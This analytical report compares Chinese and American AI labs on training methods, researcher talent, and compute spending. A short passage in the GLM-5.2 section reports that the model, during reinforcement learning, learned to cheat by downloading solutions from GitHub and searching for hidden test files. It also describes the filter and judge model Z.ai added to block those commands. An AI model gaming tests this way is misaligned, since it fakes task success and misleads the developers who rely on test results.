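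GRPO works well when attempts are short. But an agent fixing a large program may need minutes for one attempt and hours for another, and GRPO can't use any attempt at a task until the slowest has finished. By then the lab may have updated the model several times, so the early attempts no longer reflect how it behaves. Hou and Li, two Tsinghua researchers who were interns at Z.ai, went back to a value model, with only one attempt per task. Their method also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it. In their mathematics runs, it ignored tokens that had become more than six times as likely or less than 0.7 times as likely.

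They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Standard GRPO broke down after about 160 training steps. A version with the same token rule stayed stable and scored 93.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 97.3% for the new method. On SWE-Bench Verified, the public test of fixing software bugs, the model scored 23.0% before this training, 27.0% after GRPO and 29.8% after the new method. These are modest gains on one fairly small model, but Z.ai later used the method for GLM-5.2.

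For the mathematics test, the researchers trained the Qwen model before reinforcement learning on solutions in which GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, used Python for calculations. The Qwen model's score when using Python rose from 14.6% to 80.4%, slightly below the 85.0% it had scored without Python. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 97.3%. The American model's solutions therefore taught the Qwen model to use Python, and the improvement beyond its original 85.0% came from the researchers' own method. The researchers did not use GPT-OSS-120B's solutions for the coding test.

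### Moonshot's use of Muon

Moonshot's best-known contribution to training builds on Muon, an American optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The standard one, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters together. If the proposed change is *G* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction of change, Muon applies *UV*ᵀ instead. This gives every direction equal strength, so a few strong directions don't dominate the change.

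Jordan's group had shown that this worked on small models, and Moonshot made it work on larger ones. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and adjusted the size of the updates. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. In February 2025 it reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW for the same result. It later used a version of Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

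It wasn't obvious that the method would work at that size. Jordan and colleagues had estimated that Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation for a 405-billion-parameter model. *Dion* (2025) points out that this figure assumes no chip repeats another's work, but existing software couldn't avoid such repetition, so the actual increase would be larger. Z.ai and DeepSeek have since written their own software to run Muon efficiently, and both use it for their largest models.

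Later tests outside these companies support Moonshot's result. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports trials on two model designs, one of them Nvidia's, with up to 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW in both and, unlike AdamW, kept improving when the model processed more text per update. Processing more text per update makes it easier to spread training over many chips, so American companies with the largest data centers may benefit most from Moonshot's finding.

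### How Kimi K3 keeps track of a long text

In ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Kimi K3 replaces three-quarters of its attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention, which, as GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains, keeps a memory of fixed size instead of looking back at every word. For each new token, with key *k* and value *v*, the layer updates its memory *W* as follows:

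*W*new = *WD* + β(*v* − *WDk*)*k*ᵀ

The matrix *D* makes old information fade. *WDk* is what the faded memory predicts for this key, and the layer corrects a fraction β of the error. In Gated DeltaNet, an earlier design from MIT and Nvidia, the whole memory fades at one rate. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Moonshot's change was to use a separate rate for each part of the key, so the model can keep some kinds of information while it forgets others.

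A fixed-size memory must lose some information, and Z.ai rejected this approach for GLM-5. When it converted half the layers of a 9-billion-parameter model to Gated DeltaNet, the model's score on a test of retrieving information from 128,000 tokens fell from 75.3 to 64.0. But Z.ai was converting a finished model, while Moonshot built K3 around its own version and kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the layers.

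Moonshot estimates in its launch post for K3 that the new design, together with better data and training, makes K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at converting computing power into capability. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of the attention layers from that of the other changes, some of which come from the United States. K3 divides most of its parameters into 896 groups, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes K3's method of compressing the experts' work as essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

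### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 builds on GLM-5. Z.ai has described GLM-5's three rounds of reinforcement learning in detail. The round for agent work included more than 10,000 real software problems. A model trained in stages tends to lose earlier skills while it learns new ones.

Z.ai's remedy was to distill GLM-5 from its own past. It saved a copy of the model at the end of each stage and used these copies as teachers. The final model attempts a task, and each token it writes gets the score

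*A* = log *P*(token | teacher) − log *P*(token | student)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the student gives it 25%, the score is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage". For V4, DeepSeek similarly trains separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then uses them all to teach a single model. Both are forms of on-policy distillation, so a closed model such as Claude could not have been the teacher.

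American models did help Z.ai choose problems for GLM-5's training. For mathematics and science, Z.ai kept problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could. This removed problems that waste training time because nobody can solve them, perhaps because they contain a mistake. Z.ai couldn't identify these from GLM-4.7's failures alone. Without the American models, it would have had to pay experts to check the problems or use a strong open-weight model instead.

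For GLM-5.2, Z.ai focused on coding tasks that take hours. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that groups of four layers now share one indexer, which cuts computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context length of a million tokens. During training, the model learned to cheat more often than its predecessor, by downloading solutions from GitHub or searching the computer for hidden test files. Z.ai added a filter that flags suspicious commands and a second model that judges their purpose. The system blocks only the cheating command and returns a dummy response, so the rest of the attempt can continue.

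Z.ai has not disclosed the training data for GLM-5.2, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A post in Backlist's *There's a big misconception about how GLM 5.2 was trained* claims that Z.ai distilled Claude and GPT-5.5, but only to give reinforcement learning a starting point. That would be consistent with experiments on cold-start data, but Z.ai's publications don't confirm this claim.

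GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, shows how much Z.ai can still gain after pretraining. It uses the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, gmagazine reports a rise from 4.6% to 28.3%. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert argues that the gains don't come mainly from distillation. The shared pretrained model doesn't prove this, because distillation also happens in post-training. His better evidence is Z.ai's statement that it used more training environments, more varied tasks and more compute. A lab can't get those by collecting another model's answers, but it may be able to buy some of them. Lambert has heard from many sources that American data companies now sell training environments to Chinese labs, though it isn't clear how many.

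### American products built on Chinese models

Some American companies build directly on Chinese models. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor relies on Moonshot more than Thinking Machines does, because it built on the model's parameters rather than only training on its answers.

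Many more American companies sell access to Chinese models without changing them. Nvidia offered developers GLM-5.2 from July and Kimi K3 from August, and Baseten advertises GLM 5.3 as "frontier intelligence at a fraction of the cost". *BixBench3* (2026) tested GLM-5.2 on biology tasks through five hosting companies, including the American firms Fireworks, Baseten and Together. Lambert knows AI researchers who kept using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, some on their own clusters, because it was fast and simple to work with. Users can choose a Chinese model for its price or because they can run it themselves, even if a closed American model is more capable.

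### Is it more than making known ideas cheaper?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, doubts that Chinese labs have gone beyond the frontier. According to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he told CNBC in January 2026 that they were only months behind, but he saw no scientific breakthroughs from them and blamed mindset more than talent or hardware. His example of a breakthrough was a successor to the transformer, Particle.news' *DeepMind's Hassabis* reports. He spoke before the release of GLM-5, V4 and K3, but none of them would meet his standard, since all three are transformers or close variants.

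The origins of the Chinese methods mostly support him.

| Chinese contribution | Earlier work it builds on | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention (DeepSeek) | Attention: Google, 2017 | Z.ai, Moonshot, Mistral (France) |
| GRPO (DeepSeek) | PPO: OpenAI, 2017 | Z.ai, Nvidia, Allen Institute for AI |
| Muon for large models (Moonshot) | Muon: Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | Z.ai, DeepSeek |
| Kimi Delta Attention (Moonshot) | Gated DeltaNet: MIT and Nvidia, 2024 | – |
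| Distillation from earlier stages (Z.ai) | On-policy distillation: Google DeepMind; Tsinghua and Microsoft, 2023 | Related methods at DeepSeek and Nvidia |

The list of users includes only labs that describe their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they build their main models, so they may use some of these ideas or have had them first. Google offered a model with a million-token context in February 2024, two years before V4, and has never fully explained how it works. DeepSeek's efficiency techniques may therefore be new, or DeepSeek may only have been the first to publish them.

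Hassabis's standard is also strict. No American lab has replaced the transformer either, and the reasoning models that changed the field in 2024 still use it. Inventions are also hard to assign to a single country. Every transformer uses residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged and came from Microsoft's Beijing lab in 2015.

Some recent Chinese work tries to improve the residual connection, to make models better rather than cheaper. Researchers at ByteDance had widened it into several parallel streams, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. DeepSeek's fix for V4 requires the matrix that mixes the streams to have non-negative entries, with every row and column adding up to one. Mixing can then redistribute a signal but can't amplify it, however many layers there are. Raschka singles out K3's Attention Residuals,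 Moonshot's own change to how information flows between layers, as the one new component that isn't an efficiency measure. These are real inventions, though much smaller advances than the transformer.

Efficiency gains can also make models more capable. Reasoning models get better results by writing more, and agents need to keep hours of work in context. With a KV cache a tenth of the size, a lab can run up to ten times as many long attempts in the same memory, and reinforcement learning depends on such attempts. A lab that gets 2.5 times as much from its chips can also train a more capable model. If the leaders had ten times the compute and made no gains of their own, that improvement would cut their effective compute advantage to four times. But Moonshot published its design within two weeks of launching K3, so American labs can use it too, while they keep most of their own improvements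 secret. Published efficiency gains therefore advance the whole field without necessarily bringing Chinese labs closer to the lead.

Alberto argues in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* that a moderate shortage of chips makes Chinese labs more inventive and more willing to share. DeepSeek, for example, tailored V3 to the H800. But a shortage mainly encourages ideas that save computing power, and it makes other discoveries harder because some methods show their value only at scale. In Hou and Li's experiments, the new method and the improved GRPO looked about equal for the first 400 steps. When DeepSeek tried R1-Zero's method on two small models, it didn't work at all. A lab limited to short runs or small models would have abandoned both ideas.

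### Has a Chinese model been first at anything?

Chinese models have sometimes had the highest score on a particular test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat every other model on CyberGym, which measures how well models find software flaws. It scored 84.5%, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But on ExploitBench, which tests the harder task of turning a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far behind Mythos 5 at 78.0%.

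Kimi K3 has a better claim. On SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks such as building a compiler, Moonshot reports 42.0% for K3 and 35.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. A model that only imitates another can hardly surpass it, so Alberto thinks results like this count against distillation. But K3 also went through reinforcement learning, which can take a model further than imitation does. The result is still useful evidence that a Chinese lab can lead on demanding work, and it would be stronger if an independent tester repeated it. However, Fable could already partly do this work, and there is no clear case yet of a Chinese language model doing a kind of work that no American model could do at all.

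## Do Chinese labs have the researchers to lead?

As far as outsiders can tell, Chinese labs have enough able researchers to lead. More authors at the main AI conference now work in China than in the United States, and over half of DeepSeek's researchers seem to have trained and worked only in China. But the labs lack people who have run the largest training projects, and most have less freedom to spend money on ideas that may fail. Both problems come partly from having too few chips.

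### The Tsinghua circle

The Wall Street Journal traced the careers of two founders in a 2026 article that To Vima republished. Tang Jie, who co-founded Z.ai, is a 49-year-old professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and has worked on machine learning for about 25 years. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, was his student more than a decade ago. By the 2010s, other former students of Tang's were working at top Silicon Valley companies.

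This circle grew for several reasons. In 2005 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and former Princeton professor, set up an elite computer science class at Tsinghua, and one of its graduates later founded a model company in Shanghai. Chinese internet companies wanted machine learning for online shopping, and the government wanted software to recognize faces and voices. That demand supported computer-vision start-ups, including SenseTime, which trained many of the engineers who now build language models. In 2018 Beijing allowed researchers at state universities to start companies, and Tang spun Z.ai out of his lab the next year.

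Z.ai was founded three years before ChatGPT was released, so its founders' expertise can't have come from copying chatbots. But the company was already following an American lab in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3 and Z.ai set out to make something as good.

Yang finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in four years, about two years faster than usual. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that Apple wanted to hire him. His supervisor recalled that Yang returned to China because he would always regret not trying to start his own company.

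### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek is the easiest lab to study because its papers name so many contributors. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people named on its first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications. They found career histories for 201. Of these, 111 (55%) had belonged only to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had belonged to an American one, 31 of them for just a year.

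Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers. The list had grown to 356 people. Of the 271 with known histories, 145 (53.5%) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, and 80 had an American affiliation.

The update also found that 70.3% of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China, and it presents this as an American failure to keep talent. But everyone on the list had contributed to a Chinese company's papers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Chinese researchers in the United States go home. A study of a Chinese company's staff would mostly include people from those 100 and miss the 900 who stayed, so it would look as though nearly everyone had returned.

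It is odd that the share isn't closer to 100%. One likely reason is that OpenAlex confuses people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston list Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the authors' current employers. They also have Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving back and forth between China and the United States. But the Chinese journalists whose 2024 interview appears in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* say that Liang, unlike many hedge fund founders, has an entirely Chinese background.

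Mistakes like these credit people with foreign employers they never had, so the true share of homegrown staff may be above 53.5%. OpenAlex could also miss people who studied abroad but published nothing there, which would make 53.5% too high. The Economist looked at degrees instead and found that none of R1's core contributors had one from outside China. Liang said in 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas.

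Zegart and Johnston also use citation counts to argue that DeepSeek's team was more experienced than people thought. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, not far below the median of 338 for authors listed on a safety report for OpenAI's o1. The averages, about 1,060 and 4,400, were much further apart because OpenAI's list included more very well-known researchers. DeepSeek's figures may be too high. OpenAlex credits the average DeepSeek author with 61 publications, which is a lot for a team that Liang described as mostly fresh graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university.

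### Where top researchers come from and where they work

Most counts of "top" AI researchers cover people with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and use the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports results from the Paulson Institute's studies of the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist applied the same method to 600 randomly chosen papers from 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors.

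| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | About half |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | – | 12% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a first degree in China, share who remained there | 37% | 58% | 68% |

A study by the think tank Carnegie China found much the same shift. China's share of top researchers rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

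China's gain comes mostly from people who took their first degree there and stayed. If half of the 2025 authors took their first degree in China and 68% of those stayed, they make up about 34% of all authors, while everyone working in China makes up 37%. Few foreigners go there, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had gone the other way. American institutions still rely heavily on graduates of Chinese universities. About 35% of their NeurIPS authors have a first degree from China, the same share as from the United States.

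Most Chinese researchers who were already established in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 of them from the 2019 conference and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Only ten had gone to China, but they included Yang, one other start-up founder and two people who took leading roles at large technology companies.

The Economist's figures suggest more movement. Among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Both results can be true if most of those returning are recent graduates. The 28% may be too high, because Chinese researchers who join secretive American labs stop publishing and drop out of the count.

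That secrecy affects all these figures, because the best American researchers increasingly work at companies that publish little, while scientists at Chinese universities often need conference papers for promotion. Future counts may also be harder to compare. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes protests from Chinese scientific bodies after the NeurIPS organizers published rules in March that appeared to bar people from institutions under American sanctions.

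The group counted as "top" researchers is also large. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025. At The Economist's average of between six and seven authors per paper, that is about 35,000 names, including repeats. A leading lab might need a few hundred researchers. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking University and Tsinghua top Carnegie China's ranking of where elite researchers work. Universities, however, don't train frontier models. China clearly has many researchers to recruit, but these counts can't show whether its labs employ the particular few hundred they would need to lead.

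### Team sizes and pay

Leading American labs have larger teams, but the difference is modest. DeepSeek's V3 paper names almost 200 people. About 150 were researchers and engineers, and the rest labelled data or worked in business and compliance. The o1 report, published the same month, had 265 authors. The Economist counted 483 contributors to GPT-5, including marketing and design staff. By these rough measures, OpenAI had about a third more people on o1 than DeepSeek on V3, and about two and a half times as many on GPT-5. The gap in compute between leading American labs and their poorer rivals is larger, at roughly tenfold.

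The gap in pay is also large. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. DeepSeek pays junior researchers 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month plus two extra months' pay each year, for a total of about $100,000 to $200,000. American pay is about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch thinks the companies with the most compute probably also have the best people, because they can outbid everyone else.

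That is plausible for researchers who are willing and able to work in either country. But many of China's best graduates don't choose purely on salary. Researchers who had moved back told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near family outweighed long hours and fierce competition. Senior people can also earn far more in China than DeepSeek's junior pay suggests. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that the highest packages are 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year.

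### Recent moves

Many recent job moves have been between Chinese companies. According to ChinaTechNews, more than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's large internet companies in the past year. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, ByteDance's model-building unit, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. DeepSeek reportedly made investors in its first outside funding round promise not to recruit its staff, according to GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026).

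A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pretraining. Gul thinks having many model makers helps China, because it can keep competing even if one or two of them fail. But spreading experienced people and chips over a dozen companies makes it harder for any one of them to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic.

Chinese companies have also hired from American labs. The Wall Street Journal reports that Tencent recruited two Tsinghua graduates from OpenAI. ByteDance brought back a researcher from Google and within a year had built a video generator that Hollywood studios now use. Such hires can tell a lab which approaches failed at large scale. Companies rarely publish those failures, so a few hires may matter more than the totals suggest.

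Most Chinese researchers who finish graduate degrees in the United States still stay to work, but fewer now go there to begin with. The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners. Last year, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

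### Experience at the largest scale

Liang spoke to potential investors for nearly four hours in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. An English version appears in Wu's *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026). Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), had not verified the transcript but said Liang suspended a later funding round partly because he was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. The Wall Street Journal also reports him saying at the May meeting that chips, not people, were the most critical gap. He therefore probably did make this point, even if the transcript doesn't give his exact words.

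In the transcript, Liang says there is almost no difference in people between the two countries, since many of the researchers on both sides are Chinese. He concedes that Chinese talent lags overall, but calls this "essentially a compute gap," because researchers with little compute run fewer experiments.

Much of a researcher's skill is guessing which ideas will work on a large model, and people learn this by trying ideas and seeing the results. Researchers at Alibaba and Z.ai told the Journal that they often get a fifth of the high-end chips available to their peers at OpenAI and Google. At that ratio, a researcher at Z.ai would see the results of about 20 experiments for every 100 of the same size that a researcher at OpenAI sees. They could run 100 smaller experiments instead, but small experiments can be misleading, as they were for DeepSeek with R1-Zero's method.

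The staff of American labs gives Liang's view some support. When Meta set up its superintelligence lab in 2025, a leaked list described half the researchers as being from China. Many people from the same universities evidently do leading work when they have the chips. The strongest students may have been the ones who emigrated, though Liang denies this.

Emigration has probably left China short of experienced researchers. In 2019, 56% of the top researchers with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions, and Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up suggests that most of them are still there. They have gained at least six years of experience since then, many of them at companies with far more compute than Chinese labs have. Researchers in China are younger, and The Economist reports that 47% of them are students, compared with about 30% in the West.

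Liang had a reason to blame a lack of chips, since he was asking investors for money to buy as many as he could. But he also said that companies can train people quickly and that the shortage of AI talent is already easing. If he is right, having more chips would also give Chinese researchers most of the experience they lack over time.

### Research that may fail

In 2024 Liang said that people often described Chinese AI as a year or two behind, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation." Chinese companies, he said, had spent 30 years making money from technology that others invented. In his view, they had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organize talented people to innovate. Demis Hassabis has made a similar complaint about mindset, but Liang was trying to change that mindset.

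Latent attention, DeepSeek's method of saving memory, began as one young researcher's personal interest. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting it to work. Another AI researcher told interviewers that most companies would have rejected such an idea at the start because they lacked confidence.

DeepSeek deliberately leaves room for work like this. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports, from the leaked minutes, that assigned tasks should take up no more than half of employees' time. They can spend the rest on research they choose, if compute is available. Staff rarely work overtime and have no performance targets, as Royle (2026) also reports in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*. (996 means working 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.) The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo wants China to design academic programs along the same lines,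 with small teams of young people working largely unsupervised, according to CSET's *Mu-ming Poo*.

However, a lab doesn't need a relaxed culture to build strong models. Z.ai came out of Tang's Tsinghua lab, which he ran more like endurance training, with researchers sometimes finishing experiments at 3 a.m.

Caution can also be a reasonable response to having few chips. Suppose a new idea has a one in ten chance of working and needs a large experiment to test. A lab with enough chips for only one such experiment will usually use them for something safer, but a lab that can test ten different ideas has a 65% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on Qwen, said in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* that Chinese companies use most of their compute to deliver current projects, while OpenAI has plenty left for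 exploring future designs. Laila Khawaja, an analyst at Gavekal Technologies, told the Journal that American companies spend much more on exploratory research that could lead to big advances.

Epoch AI notes that having few chips can also encourage risk, because a lab that can't outspend its rivals has more reason to try an unusual method that might save a lot of compute. A failed attempt also costs more when the training run is many times larger. Latent attention fits this pattern, since it was worth the risk to DeepSeek, which needed to save memory.

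Liang's two explanations are both partly right. Chips don't seem to be the whole problem, because DeepSeek developed latent attention with far less money than ByteDance or Alibaba had. But DeepSeek wasn't poor by Chinese standards. It had a hedge fund behind it, about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips and no outside investors asking for products. Few other Chinese start-ups could have spent months on an idea that might not work.

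DeepSeek now has outside investors too, after raising $7 billion in a round that closed in June. Liang told them that its next major goal is continuous learning, which would let a model keep improving from experience after its initial training. He admitted his team doesn't yet know how to achieve it. Unlike R1, continuous learning would test whether DeepSeek can reach a goal before another lab has shown it's possible.

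## Is computing power a tighter limit than skill?

Computing power is probably a tighter limit than skill for most Chinese labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and the gap has grown since. A skilled team can make up for much of that gap, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, but no Chinese lab has yet taken the overall lead.

### How large is the gap?

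MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI compared those accounts with press reports of Anthropic's spending.

| | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | All of 2025 | January–September 2025 | January–June 2025 |
| Compute for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
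| Total, at a yearly rate | $6.8 billion | $240 million | $384 million |

At these yearly rates, Anthropic spent 11 times as much as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. The true ratio may be slightly lower, because the two Chinese companies were probably spending faster by December. For research and training alone, Anthropic spent a little over seven times as much as the two combined. But they don't share their chips, and Anthropic spent 11 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax.

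Newer accounts show a wider gap. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent another $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. For the Chinese companies, research spending plus cost of sales gives a rough ceiling on compute spending, since the total also includes staff and other costs. In the first half of 2026, that total was $393 million for MiniMax, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), and about $425 million for Z.ai, based on figures from the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Even if all of that money went on compute, Anthropic spent 11 times as much as the two combined, up from six times in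 the first half of 2025 by the same calculation.

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over that year, so much of the extra compute must have gone to serving customers, and its lead in research may have grown less. Still, the leaders plan to keep growing. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure.

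MiniMax and Z.ai are small companies, and ByteDance and Alibaba can afford far more computing power. But national totals, which include these larger companies, also favor the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, and the five largest American developers together used about 6.1 million. For all of China, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates, made separately by colleagues. One analyst counted chips, including smuggled and rented ones, and reached 2.7 million H100 equivalents. The other added up the work that Chinese companies need chips for and reached 2.8 million. The second analyst warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

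### Most research compute goes to experiments

The training run that produces a finished model accounts for a minority of what a lab spends on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how many calculations each released model needed, converted them into chip-hours priced at roughly $1.50 to $3 each, and compared the resulting cost with each company's total spending on research compute.

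| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share used for final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Left for other research | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

The last row covers spending on trial runs, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Small trial runs can mislead, so researchers have to repeat promising tests at larger sizes, which uses a lot of compute. If a proper test of one idea cost $5 million, these budgets would let MiniMax test about 20 ideas and OpenAI about 900, although OpenAI would need bigger tests for its bigger models. A shortage of chips therefore delays finding new methods as well as training the next model.

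A lab that can learn from the leaders what works should be able to skip many experiments and use more of its compute for final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, but a single video model accounted for about 40% of its training cost. Without its video models, the share of its compute used for final runs falls to about 12%, or somewhat more if its video research is also excluded. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Neither company seems to have replaced most of its own research by copying, though these figures count generating synthetic data as research. Denain and Wu also caution that three companies are too few for firm conclusions.

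### Why a tenfold gap is hard to cancel

In an April 2026 article, Epoch AI asked whether labs with less compute could make up for it by using their chips more efficiently. To close the gap, the savings would have to help these labs more than they help the leaders. If a new method halves the compute every lab needs to train a model, the leaders will still have the same advantage in compute, such as ten times as much.

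Faster innovation is unlikely to provide that advantage. Some of the best inventions help the richest labs most, because the savings from a design such as the transformer grow with the size of the training run. Testing whether an idea's savings grow this way also takes a lot of compute.

Borrowing the leaders' ideas doesn't favor followers much either, since the leaders can borrow from followers too, especially from labs that publish their models. Epoch AI notes that even if a follower understood a new method the day it came out, a new training run might take three months, while the leader kept improving. Of the three routes in its article, only distillation clearly favors the follower, and Epoch expects it to narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

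Epoch's historical evidence, the record of discoveries at OpenAI and Google, is weaker. Both companies also employed many of the best researchers, so it's unclear from their record how much was due to chips and how much to skill. Epoch also accepts that an unexpected breakthrough could let a lab with less computing power get ahead.

Chinese labs already do better than their compute alone would suggest. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or a little over fourfold a year. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute has as much as OpenAI had about 20 months earlier (log 10 ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 1.6 years). Yet Chinese models trail by only about seven months on Epoch's index. Part of the 13-month difference comes from methods that have spread through the field, which a lab can use without unusual skill. Distillation and the labs' own ideas presumably account for some of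 it too. The largest Chinese companies may also have more than a tenth of OpenAI's compute, which would make their expected lag shorter than 20 months.

### Does Kimi K3 prove that skill matters more?

About a week before Moonshot launched K3, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that after the launch, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that a small lab with good judgement can greatly reduce the compute needed to build a frontier model. It also reports that SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said a small, very talented team had made up for much of the compute shortage with strong research on reinforcement learning, architecture and data.

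K3's history supports Patel's view of the team's skill, because the model came from months of planned research. Yang Zhilin had described at an Nvidia conference in March the work on its architecture and training methods, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

A rough estimate suggests that a lab like Moonshot could also afford the final run. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, reports the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), and Tang Jie of Z.ai says that Chinese labs train on 30 to 50 trillion tokens. With 40 trillion, pretraining would need

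6 × 104 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 calculations.

An Nvidia H800 running at a quarter of its maximum speed would need 28 million hours for this. Ten thousand of them would finish in about four months, which would cost $56 million at $2 per chip-hour.

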